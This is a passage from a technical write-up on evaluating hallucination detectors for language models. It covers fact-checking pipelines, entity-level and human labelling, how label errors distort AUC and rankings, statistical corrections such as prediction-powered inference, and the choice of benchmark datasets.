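All these scores measure the model that wrote the text, not a detector. Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported, whereas a detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Subtracting a FActScore from 100% may not give the base rate of unsupported claims, because FActScore averages over responses rather than claims. Responses A and C have an average factual precision of 75%, but 20 of their 45 claims are unsupported, so the base rate is 44%, not 25%.

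A pipeline can also get the average right while mislabelling many claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Anyone testing a detector therefore needs figures for agreement on individual claims. The automated version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but when Zhao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 786 individual facts, only 70% matched. Their annotators could use the whole web, which accounts for some of the gap. VeriFastScore's scores for whole models correlate at 0.94 with VeriScore's, but it reproduces only 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label.

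### What later pipelines changed

Much of the work since 2024 has aimed to reduce cost. According to Zhao and colleagues, SAFE takes about 28 minutes and costs $0.49 per response, partly because it searches five times for each fact. Their method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search for each fact that Wikipedia does not support. It agreed with the human labels on 89% of the 786 facts, compared with 84% for SAFE, at about a seventh of the cost. They suggest that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and noise. BAFE cannot correct a false claim that the Wikipedia check accepts, because it runs no web search for that claim.

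Rajendhran and colleagues trained a single model, VeriFastScore, to extract and judge all the claims at once. It is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, which needs about 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical response. Extraction has also become more cautious. Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built, skips a sentence if it has two plausible readings and the context doesn't settle which is meant.

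The most recent comparison is in *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its verifier groups claims about the same entity, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, which has 6,954 human-labelled claims, but the number of searches is averaged over two datasets.

| Method | Searches per response | Unsupported claims passed as supported | Extraction F1 |
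|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% | 31% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% | 57% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% | 46% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 36% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 42% | 65% |

Even the best of these pipelines would label more than a third of the hallucinated claims as sound. Claude Opus 4.8 without search did better than three of the pipelines, but on the study's other dataset it labelled 69% of the unsupported claims as sound. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older prompted pipelines ran on GPT-4.1 and might improve with a newer model. The extraction scores come from matching claims by their wording, so an extractor that splits text into smaller claims than the human annotators did loses points even if every claim is correct.

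EAVer's confidence predicted its errors poorly. Its verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it judged with high confidence and 80% of those it judged with the lowest confidence, but only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues think these middle claims sound familiar and so lead to broad searches. For "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", a search may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread.

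### Labelling entities instead of claims

Obeso and colleagues label entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, exactly as they appear in the response. Because they never rewrite the text, they don't have to map verdicts back to it. Their annotator, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, reads the prompt and response, picks out the shortest span containing each entity, searches for evidence, and marks the span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", with a short note on the reason.

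Under the instructions, an entity must be correct in its sentence, so a real person in the wrong role should fail. The annotator should overlook small technicalities and choose "Insufficient Information" rather than guess when a detail is obscure. Obeso and colleagues count both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a true date that the search can't confirm is labelled as a hallucination. A detector trained on such labels might learn to flag obscure facts as well as false ones. Spans labelled "Insufficient Information" need to be treated separately, as undetermined claims are.

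The annotator can also hallucinate. Obeso and colleagues describe one that flagged an investment by Accel Partners in a response that never mentioned the firm. They therefore discard any span that doesn't match the response word for word. This removes invented spans, but the annotator can still mislabel spans that do appear in the response.

Entity labels suit a detector that has to flag text as it appears, since a name or date has clear boundaries and the detector needn't wait for the end of the sentence. They work less well when the error is in how entities are related. In the Jansson sentence, the European Athletics Championships and the year 1986 are both real, but she did not win a medal there, and no single name or date contains that error. An annotator that marks the event labels a correct name as a hallucination, while one that marks the whole phrase loses the clear boundaries. Some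 errors involve no entity at all, such as a statement that a drug raises blood pressure when it lowers it.

In practice, Obeso and colleagues' annotator sometimes marks a longer phrase rather than just an entity. A random sample of its spans includes "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" alongside plain dates and surnames. Long phrases are the minority, since half of all spans are at most 5 tokens long and 90% are at most 13.

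As a compromise, Wang and colleagues link pairs of entities that a sentence connects by a checkable fact. For complicated sentences, they check each link with the full sentence in view. If a link is still unresolved, they write a claim about that part only and search again. This would place the Jansson error in the link between her and the championships. But the method still produces one verdict per sentence, so it doesn't identify the words a token-level detector should flag.

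### The audit of the entity labels

In one of their two main checks on the labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person search the web and label 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing the annotating model's verdicts. The person's labels matched the model's on 42 spans (84%). With so few spans, the 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 92%. The sample also contained only spans that the annotating model had picked out, so it couldn't reveal hallucinations that the model had missed.

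In the second check, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert errors at recorded places, such as a changed date or a misattributed quotation. They ran the annotator on 100 of these texts. It found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The annotator gave the right verdict on all 729 inserted errors that fell within spans it marked. The other 175 were in text it never marked, so these misses came from extraction, and a better search engine would not have prevented them. The false alarms may matter more. If 20% of the entities in real responses were hallucinated and the same error rates applied, about 44% of the spans labelled as hallucinated would contain no hallucination. Obeso and colleagues add that real responses are probably harder to check than rephrased Wikipedia text, so the true error rates could be higher. Labelling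 errors limit the score that even a perfect detector could get.

### When the labels and a detector come from the same kind of verifier

If a verifier supplies the labels, one of the detectors in the test may be another verifier with the same search engine and a similar model. A misleading page will often lead both to the same error, and the test then counts that error as a correct answer.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and the verifier used to label them catches 12 and marks the other 8 as true. A second verifier, which is being tested, makes the same mistakes. It flags the same 12 claims, so its precision and recall against the labels are perfect. A probe flags those 12 and also 4 of the 8 that both verifiers missed. Its precision against the labels is only 75%, although all 16 of its flags are correct. The test therefore ranks the second verifier above the probe, even though the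 probe caught more of the false claims.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on VeriScore's verdicts and tested it against VeriScore's verdicts on other responses. This was reasonable because they wanted a faster substitute for VeriScore. But the correlation of 0.80 between the two pipelines' scores for single responses measures how closely VeriFastScore reproduces VeriScore's scores, and both could be wrong about the same claims. GPT-4o with a prompt reached a correlation of only 0.33. It missed 71% of VeriScore's claims, perhaps partly because it was given only a few examples of how VeriScore splits text.

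A pipeline may not reproduce its own labels when it is run again. Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-4.1 on the VeriFastScore test data, whose labels came from an earlier VeriScore run. The new run marked as supported 55% of the claims that the earlier run had marked unsupported. The model, the search results and the matching of claims could all have contributed to this disagreement. Whatever the cause, a detector's score on such labels depends partly on which run produced them.

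Changing the annotator is a useful but incomplete check. When Obeso and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4 as the annotator for 224 responses, their probes' AUC rose by only about 0.01. The result doesn't depend much on which of the two models does the labelling, but both come from the same company and may share errors that this comparison wouldn't reveal.

The choice of examples can also introduce circularity. For some of the SciHal training data, the organisers kept only claims that an expert and a language model had labelled the same way. This excluded claims that the expert labelled correctly but the model did not. The test data consisted of disagreements that further experts had resolved, and the same entailment model scored 0.50 after training on the agreed cases but 0.57 after training on disputed ones.

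Valjakka and colleagues recommend a small human-labelled set, which can expose this circularity if the labellers don't see any verifier's verdict. The set should include claims on which the verifier and the detectors agree, because a sample of only disagreements can't reveal their shared mistakes.

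## Human labels, their errors and what the errors do to results

People also make labelling errors, sometimes many. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), 18 fluent English speakers compared sentences from model answers with source documents, some very long. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two who agreed should have been right about 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). The shortfall is small, but it suggests that people tend to get the same sentences wrong.

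### A protocol for human labelling

Annotators should start from the written criterion and practise on claims from outside the test. For each claim they need the prompt and the full response, because they can't judge "She won a medal" without knowing who "she" is. They also need whatever evidence the criterion allows. If they save the passage that settled each label, someone else can check the label without repeating the search.

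Annotators should not see the detector's scores or a verifier's verdicts. A verifier's fluent explanation can persuade a tired annotator, and labels that follow a model's output are no use for testing that model. The tester should also mix flagged and unflagged claims in random order, so that the order doesn't reveal which claims were flagged.

Two people should independently label at least a random subset of the claims, as Valjakka and colleagues arranged for 300 of their answers. The tester should compute kappa from the labels they gave before any discussion, because discussion brings people into agreement whether or not they are right. A third person then decides the disputed claims after reading both labels and the saved evidence.

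Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues settled disputes by voting. Two annotators labelled each sentence, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. After a first round covering a third of the data, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement, dropped the least reliable, and had three people label the rest of the data. Adding votes only after a disagreement saves money, but nobody rereads a sentence if the first two annotators agree on the wrong label. The third reader should therefore also check some of the agreed claims.

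The tester should also record each ambiguous claim, with both original labels and the reason for the doubt. A claim is ambiguous if the evidence is available but two careful people can interpret the evidence or the claim differently. If the evidence is missing, the claim is "undetermined" instead.

### What cleaning did to a ranking of verifiers

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how much bad labels matter. They used 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 public benchmarks, left after removing statements that a model judged impossible to verify and statements that copied the document. Each pair had a label for whether the document supports the statement.

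To avoid rereading all 1,749 pairs, they ran four large models as verifiers and picked out the pairs where at least one model contradicted the label. Another model checked whether the verifier's reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful. This left 344 pairs, and two of the authors read each one, taking about four minutes per pair. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all pairs) and 159 ambiguous pairs (9.1%). In the other 68, the model was wrong.

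The readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the pairs, and they rechecked cases where one of them might have made a mistake. Of the ambiguous pairs, 38% had incomplete or indirect context, such as a document that never gives a person's full name when the statement does. Another 30% had wording with more than one reasonable meaning, and 20% depended on background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United. Most of the rest were ambiguous because of rounding.

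The errors were also uneven across the two labels. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a benchmark of news summaries, cleaning reduced the number of statements labelled unsupported from 47 to 21 and raised the number labelled supported from 47 to 62. A detector test using the original labels would have counted many supported statements as hallucinations.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous pairs and scored the verifiers again. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

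| Verifier | Before cleaning | Rank | After cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for verification, fell from second place to fifth after cleaning. It had seemed slightly better than o1 but was now 4.2 points worse.

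I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The search could only find errors where a large general model disagreed with the label, so mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared are still in the data. The readers also saw the model's reasoning before they decided. Both of these could favour general models over MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four search models out of the ranking, which removes the most direct advantage, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. They also warn against applying the combined 16% figure to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the sample and read only a fifth of it.

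RAGTruth seems to have the opposite problem, which is that its annotators missed hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined set and finds 1,546 cases that differ. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no hallucination. The largest group of added passages, 39%, are generalisations that go beyond the source, and 25% are errors of number or logic. Some of the generalisations may reflect a stricter reading of the criterion, but a wrong number should count as a hallucination under any reading.

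### Hard claims, differing annotators and lapses

Annotators can get a label wrong because the claim is hard, because they lack some knowledge or habit that others have, or because they weren't paying attention. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these causes into one model. The probability that annotator $i$ labels claim $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ is

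$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(\mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt})$$

where $\Phi$ converts any number into a probability. The term $\mu_j$ stands for the claim's true label, $\beta_j$ for its difficulty, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's lasting tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for anything particular to that occasion, such as fatigue.

When annotators must mark claims as true, false or unverifiable, their labels can vary for several reasons. "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is hard for anyone to label, because "false" and "unverifiable" are both defensible. An annotator with medical knowledge may label a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures correctly every time, while one without it may get it wrong every time. An annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another has had a lapse.

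Having more annotators label each claim removes most lapses, and shorter sessions and a random order of claims also reduce them. Extra annotators help little with hard claims, because they find those claims hard too. For those claims, the tester has to clarify the labelling rule or collect the annotators' reasons. To address differences between annotators, the tester needs to train them or use specialists.

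A tester can't tell these causes apart with only one label per claim. Several annotators have to label the same claims, and some have to label a few claims again weeks later.

Chew and colleagues tried the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, which is close to judging whether evidence supports a claim. Two months later they judged whether the labels and the explanations for them made sense. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about 2.1 times the odds of a labelling error, and an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 1.35 times the odds. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error, but "ambiguous" was defined using the annotators' own judgements, so part of that link follows from the definition. The study provides little evidence about lapses, because its two "occasions"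 were two ways of scoring the same label.

Annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so asking people to recheck their own work is a poor way to find ambiguity.

### How random label errors lower the AUC

Suppose some labels are wrong, but the errors are independent of the detector's score among truly hallucinated claims and among truly sound ones. Let $a$ be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are correct, $b$ the share of "sound" labels that are correct, and $A$ the true AUC. The observed AUC is the probability that a random claim labelled hallucinated scores higher than a random claim labelled sound. Each of the two labels can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

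| Claim labelled hallucinated is really | Claim labelled sound is really | Probability of this case | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | sound | $ab$ | $A$ |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| sound | sound | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| sound | hallucinated | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(A-0.5)$$

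Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the four-case sum for uncertainty scores. The short form also follows from a result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019).

Audits usually report the labeller's recall and false positive rate, and converting these to $a$ and $b$ requires a base rate. The audit by Obeso and colleagues found a recall of 80.6% and a false positive rate of 15.8%. For 1,000 claims, those rates give the following results.

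| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucinated" labels: correct / all | 403 / 482 | 161 / 288 |
| "Sound" labels: correct / all | 421 / 518 | 674 / 712 |
| $a$ | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| $b$ | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| $a+b-1$ | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Observed AUC of a perfect detector | 0.82 | 0.75 |

If $a+b$ is greater than 1, errors of this kind don't change which of two detectors scores higher on average, but they shrink the gap between them. At the 20% base rate, a true AUC difference of 0.06 appears as 0.03, so the tester needs many more claims to detect it.

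### When the detector shares the labeller's errors

Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for their best probe on Llama-3.3-70B. They don't compare this with their audit. The formula limits even a perfect detector to a measured AUC of about 0.82, whatever the base rate, if errors are independent and occur at the audit's rates. So either the test labels are more accurate than the audit suggests, or the probe shares some of the annotator's errors.

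The labels may be cleaner, because the probe's AUC covers only spans that the annotator marked, so an error the annotator never marked can't count as a wrong label. With no misses, $b$ would be 1 and the limit would rise to 0.93 at a base rate of 50%, but only to 0.81 at 20%. The probe may also share the annotator's errors, since it learned from the same annotator's labels.

To check whether the probe shares the annotator's errors, a tester can have people label a random sample of the test spans, then compute the probe's AUC on that sample with the annotator's labels and again with the human labels. If the human labels are more accurate and the annotator's errors are independent of the probe's scores, the AUC should be higher with the human labels. A clearly lower AUC with the human labels points to shared errors.

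An experiment by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues shows how much label errors can change results. They computed F1 scores for the same detectors against careful human labels, against human labels with 15% flipped at random, and against labels from a language model that matched the human ones 74.9% of the time.

| Detector | Human labels | Random flips | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.613 | 0.929 |
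| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.607 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 0.675 | 0.611 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.708 |

Randomly flipping labels lowered every score. The model's labels contained more errors, yet they raised every score, with the largest gains for the two prompted judges. The labelling model appears to be the same judge without the added examples, which would explain why the prompted judges gained most. The gap between the first and last detectors is 0.03 on the human labels and 0.22 on the model's labels.

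A detector's scores and the labels used to test it can also share errors without sharing a model. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of labelling answers. Some of the measures rise with the length of an answer, and long answers tend to be marked wrong when labels are based on word overlap with a short reference. With these labels, counting tokens was competitive with the uncertainty measures. When a language model judged the answers, token counts ranked last.

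Exact-match grading of numbers or multiple-choice letters largely avoids this problem, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). But the problem returns if the grader fails every answer it can't parse and long answers are harder to parse.

### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Checking 10,000 claims by hand is rarely affordable, but a few hundred human labels can correct the totals from a machine. The older method comes from medical screening, where it turns the share of positive tests into an estimate of how many people are ill. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. If the labeller has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and marks a share $p$ of the claims as hallucinated, the estimated base rate is

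$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

With the audit's error rates, an observed hallucination rate of 30% is corrected to (0.300 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or about 22%. The labeller misses some hallucinations but wrongly flags a larger number of sound claims, because sound claims are far more common.

Prediction-powered inference measures the average error of machine labels directly, without using their error rates. Suppose a machine labels 10,000 claims and marks 30% as hallucinated. People label a random 200 claims from the same source and mark 46 as hallucinated, while the machine marks 62 of those 200. The machine overcounts by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the estimated hallucination rate is 30% − 8% = 22%.

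A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\bar{M}_{\text{all}} - \bar{M}_{\text{human}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{human}}$ is the share of the human-labelled sample that people marked, $\bar{M}_{\text{human}}$ is the share of that sample that the machine marked, and $\bar{M}_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the large set that the machine marked. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the machine's marks, and setting it to 1 gives the calculation above. With $\lambda$ = 0.52, roughly the best value here, the estimate is 0.23 + 0.52 × (0.30 − 0.31), or 22.5%.

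The methods differ in precision. The margins below come from the published variance formulas, with the audit's error rates, a true base rate of 22%, 200 human labels and 10,000 machine labels as inputs.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.7 points |
| Base-rate correction | ±8.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

At these error rates, the 10,000 machine labels are worth about 100 extra human ones. The base-rate correction does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses the human sample only to estimate the error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the base-rate correction in large samples. A more accurate machine labeller would make all three corrections more useful.

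Lee and colleagues show that the base-rate correction stays valid when the human sample and the large set have different base rates, if the labeller's error rates depend only on whether a claim is truly hallucinated. This is one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which in its standard form needs a random sample from the set it corrects.

Error rates often depend on more than the true label. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a judge's recall minus its false positive rate on biology questions, counting correct answers as positive. The result was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. The correction divides by this quantity, so when it is small, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large mistake in the estimate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for two models made the better one appear worse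 with high confidence. The 22% above is therefore only an illustration, since the audit used rewritten Wikipedia passages rather than natural responses.

The same problem arises when a tester corrects a detector's precision. Precision is the base rate of hallucinations among flagged claims, but a labeller may make more errors on those claims than on others, especially if it makes the same errors as the detector. Error rates from the whole test set would then give the wrong correction. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the flagged claims and apply prediction-powered inference to that group. Recall also requires a random sample of unflagged claims, to estimate how many hallucinations the detector missed. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to the precision of the top few items in a ranking.

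All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the estimated error rates describe the machine's agreement with the annotators instead of its accuracy. A tester who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for them too, but only if human and machine errors are independent given the true label. That is doubtful for hard claims, which both may get wrong, so a few hundred claims labelled by two annotators and a third reader are usually a better use of the budget than a larger number labelled once.

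## Choosing test data and splitting it

Labelling is expensive, so many testers start from a dataset that someone else has labelled. Whether it fits depends on which criterion the labels follow, whether people or models assigned them, and whether each label covers a token, an entity, a claim or a whole answer. It also depends on who wrote the text and whether the errors arose naturally or somebody inserted them.

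### What the main datasets contain

The same detector can score very differently on whole responses than on passages within them. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to find the hallucinated passages in RAGTruth. The model's F1 was 78.7% for deciding which responses contained a hallucination, but only 52.7% for marking the same characters as the annotators. GPT-4 Turbo, given a prompt, scored 63.4% and 28.3% on the same two tasks. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses RAGTruth but scores whole answers, so its results are comparable only with the whole-response figures.

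A tester who inserts errors into a text knows exactly where each one is, which is why Obeso and colleagues used inserted errors to audit their annotator. But Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues argue in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025) that changing words in human text can produce unrealistic errors. For example, an inserted date may clash with the rest of its paragraph, while a date that a model made up usually fits.

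Natural errors can be scarce. ChatGPT rarely hallucinated on common questions in 2023, so *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) used Google result counts to find subjects the model probably knew little about. Rare subjects supply more errors, but this higher base rate of errors means that precision measured on them won't hold for everyday questions.

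The table compares eight candidates. The errors in all of them arose naturally.

| Dataset | Criterion | Who labels | Unit | Whose text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Support in the given source | People | Passage of any length | Six models from 2023 |
| FActScore biographies | Support in Wikipedia | People | Atomic claim | InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Perplexity |
| HalluEntity | Same as FActScore | People; GPT-4o mapped their labels to words | Word or short phrase | ChatGPT |
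| LongFact and LongFact++, as used by Obeso and colleagues | Support in web search | Claude with web search | Entity | Five open models |
| WildHallucinations | Support in web pages | Automatic pipeline | Atomic claim | Fifteen models |
| AVeriTeC | Web evidence, with four possible verdicts | People | Whole claim | People |
| TriviaQA | Agreement with a reference answer | The tester's own grader | Short answer | Any model the tester runs |
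| SALT | Correctness | A program | Number, word or similar | Any model the tester runs |

RAGTruth's 2,965 inputs are retrieved passages for everyday questions, records of restaurants and bars, and news articles. Six models responded to each input. Hallucinations appear in 66% of Mistral-7B's responses but 14% of GPT-4's, and the four open models produced 93% of the hallucinated passages. Recall on RAGTruth therefore mostly measures how well a detector finds the errors of open models from 2023. *LUMINA* (2025) also tests on a later extension with responses from Llama-3-8B, which is now an old model too.

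HalluEntity covers 157 of the FActScore biographies. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o attach each fact's label to the matching words in the biography, such as a date or a birthplace, and then checked the result by hand. They divided the whole text into 18,785 "entities", including words such as "he" and "on", which are always labelled as not hallucinated. Overall, 15% of entities are hallucinated, but the rate among named entities often exceeds 30%.

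LongFact is a set of 2,280 prompts with no responses or labels. Obeso and colleagues found that its prompts often drew vague answers, so they wrote LongFact++, which is ten times larger. It has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, about 1,000 requests for text with citations, 500 biographies and 500 questions about court cases. They chose landmark cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones. They also told the models to give as many specific details as possible, which encourages hallucination.

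WildHallucinations consists of prompts about people, places and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. Many of these subjects have no Wikipedia page. AVeriTeC consists of real claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated. It is suitable for testing verifiers but poor for testing probes, because no language model wrote the claims.

### SALT, a benchmark with computed answers

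Any large set of labelled facts probably contains some wrong labels. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this by using tasks for which a program can compute the complete answer. Its benchmark, SALT, can generate new problems at any time, so a tester can use problems no model saw in training. The main results come from six tasks.

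| Task | What the model has to write | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a sequence, with A and T swapped and C and G swapped | 28,972 |
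| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |

The model puts its final answer between markers. A program splits the answer at commas or spaces, then compares each unit with the correct unit in the same position. Only an exact match counts, so if the correct unit is 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong. Extra units also count as wrong.

Under this rule, if the correct list is "red blue green black" and the model writes "red green black", only "red" counts as correct, because the later words have each moved up one place. Amit and colleagues also tried a matching method that allows for gaps, and the models' measured accuracy rose, especially in logic. They kept the strict rule because a number in the wrong row of a matrix is a real mistake. But the strict rule makes the labels harder to predict, since the program marks "green" as an error even though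 it belongs in the list.

They ran more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and tested two kinds of detector: scores computed from token probabilities, and the model's stated confidence. The probability scores ranked errors better, and the best of them was the sum of the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens. They did not test probes.

Amit and colleagues computed AUC both across the pooled units from all responses and within each response. A score can get a high pooled AUC by assigning low confidence to every unit of a hard problem, even if it doesn't separate wrong units from correct ones. Within single responses, AUC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7, which is little better than guessing. Pooled AUC was higher when the unit was a whole line, such as a row of a matrix, than when it was a single entry. They suggest that the strict position rule may explain part of this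 gap.

Accuracy fell as responses went on, and errors tended to follow other errors. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later units were correct only about half the time. To test whether this was only because hard problems produce many errors, Amit and colleagues took DNA answers, corrupted or corrected some of the earlier units, and had the model write the next unit again. Corrupting units lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it, so earlier errors do cause later ones. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten units. Longer answers also reduced accuracy, but 95% of that effect had appeared by about the 67th unit.

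Models trained to reason step by step got more units right than otherwise identical models, with a median improvement of about 78%. But their AUC fell by a median of about 5%, and by 11.6% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. AUC may have fallen because reasoning removes the obvious errors and leaves those that look sound. Calibration improved, but the higher accuracy accounted for that.

These findings may not apply to factual claims. Amit and colleagues ranked the confidence scores by AUC on SALT and two other benchmarks. When whole lines were scored, the rankings on SALT and AIME, a mathematics competition, correlated at 0.68, but agreement with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, was weak. SALT's errors are mostly slips in calculating, copying or reasoning, whereas an invented birthday comes from missing knowledge. SALT is therefore most useful for studying how detectors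 perform when the labels have no noise.

### Text from the model that the probe reads

A probe checks a model's hidden states for signs of guessing, so that model should normally have written the test text. Suppose GPT-4 correctly writes that a chemist was born on 14 March, and the probe is then run on a small Llama model processing that sentence. If the Llama model has learned nothing about the chemist, its hidden states may look much the same as they would for an invented date. The probe's score would then reflect what the Llama model has learned, not whether GPT-4 was guessing.

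Uncertainty measures have the same problem. Yeh and colleagues used 17 other models to score ChatGPT's biographies. With Llama-3-8B, token probability and entropy each had an AUC of 0.57, and the best of five methods reached 0.78. These figures measure how well Llama-3-8B can judge ChatGPT's text, not how well its uncertainty would reveal its own errors.

The tester can collect hidden states after the model has finished writing by running the prompt and response through the same model again. The states will be the same, apart from small rounding differences, as long as the tokens and formatting are identical. Leaving out the original system prompt, for example, will change the states.

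A tester may have good reason to use another model's text, for example because the model that wrote it is closed or because expensive labels can be reused. The loss in performance can also be small. When Obeso and colleagues tried probes on other models' text, AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model. The tester should give the reason for using another model's text, and should still run the final test on text from the model that the detector will monitor.

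### Old questions and outdated answers

TriviaQA's questions and answers have been on the public web since 2017, so language models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorised an answer will hallucinate less on that question than on a new one of the same difficulty. This makes the base rate of hallucinations too low, and a detector may do well by telling memorised answers from the rest. A model that grades the answers may have memorised them too. To check for this, a tester can add questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends and see whether the results change.

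Old answers can also become wrong. SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but the answer is now India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

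| Question set | Released | Answer can change | Outdated, among those | Outdated, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Outdated answers are a minor problem for TriviaQA but a serious one for BoolQ and TruthfulQA. The true rates of outdated answers may be somewhat lower than measured, because human reviewers rejected about 10% of a sample of the search results, and a wrong search result can make a valid answer look outdated.

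Outdated answer keys affect some models more than others. On the questions in Natural Questions whose answers can change over time, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the old key 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for Llama-2-7B. A detector test that used the old key would label these correct answers as hallucinations, so a detector that rightly accepted them would lose points.

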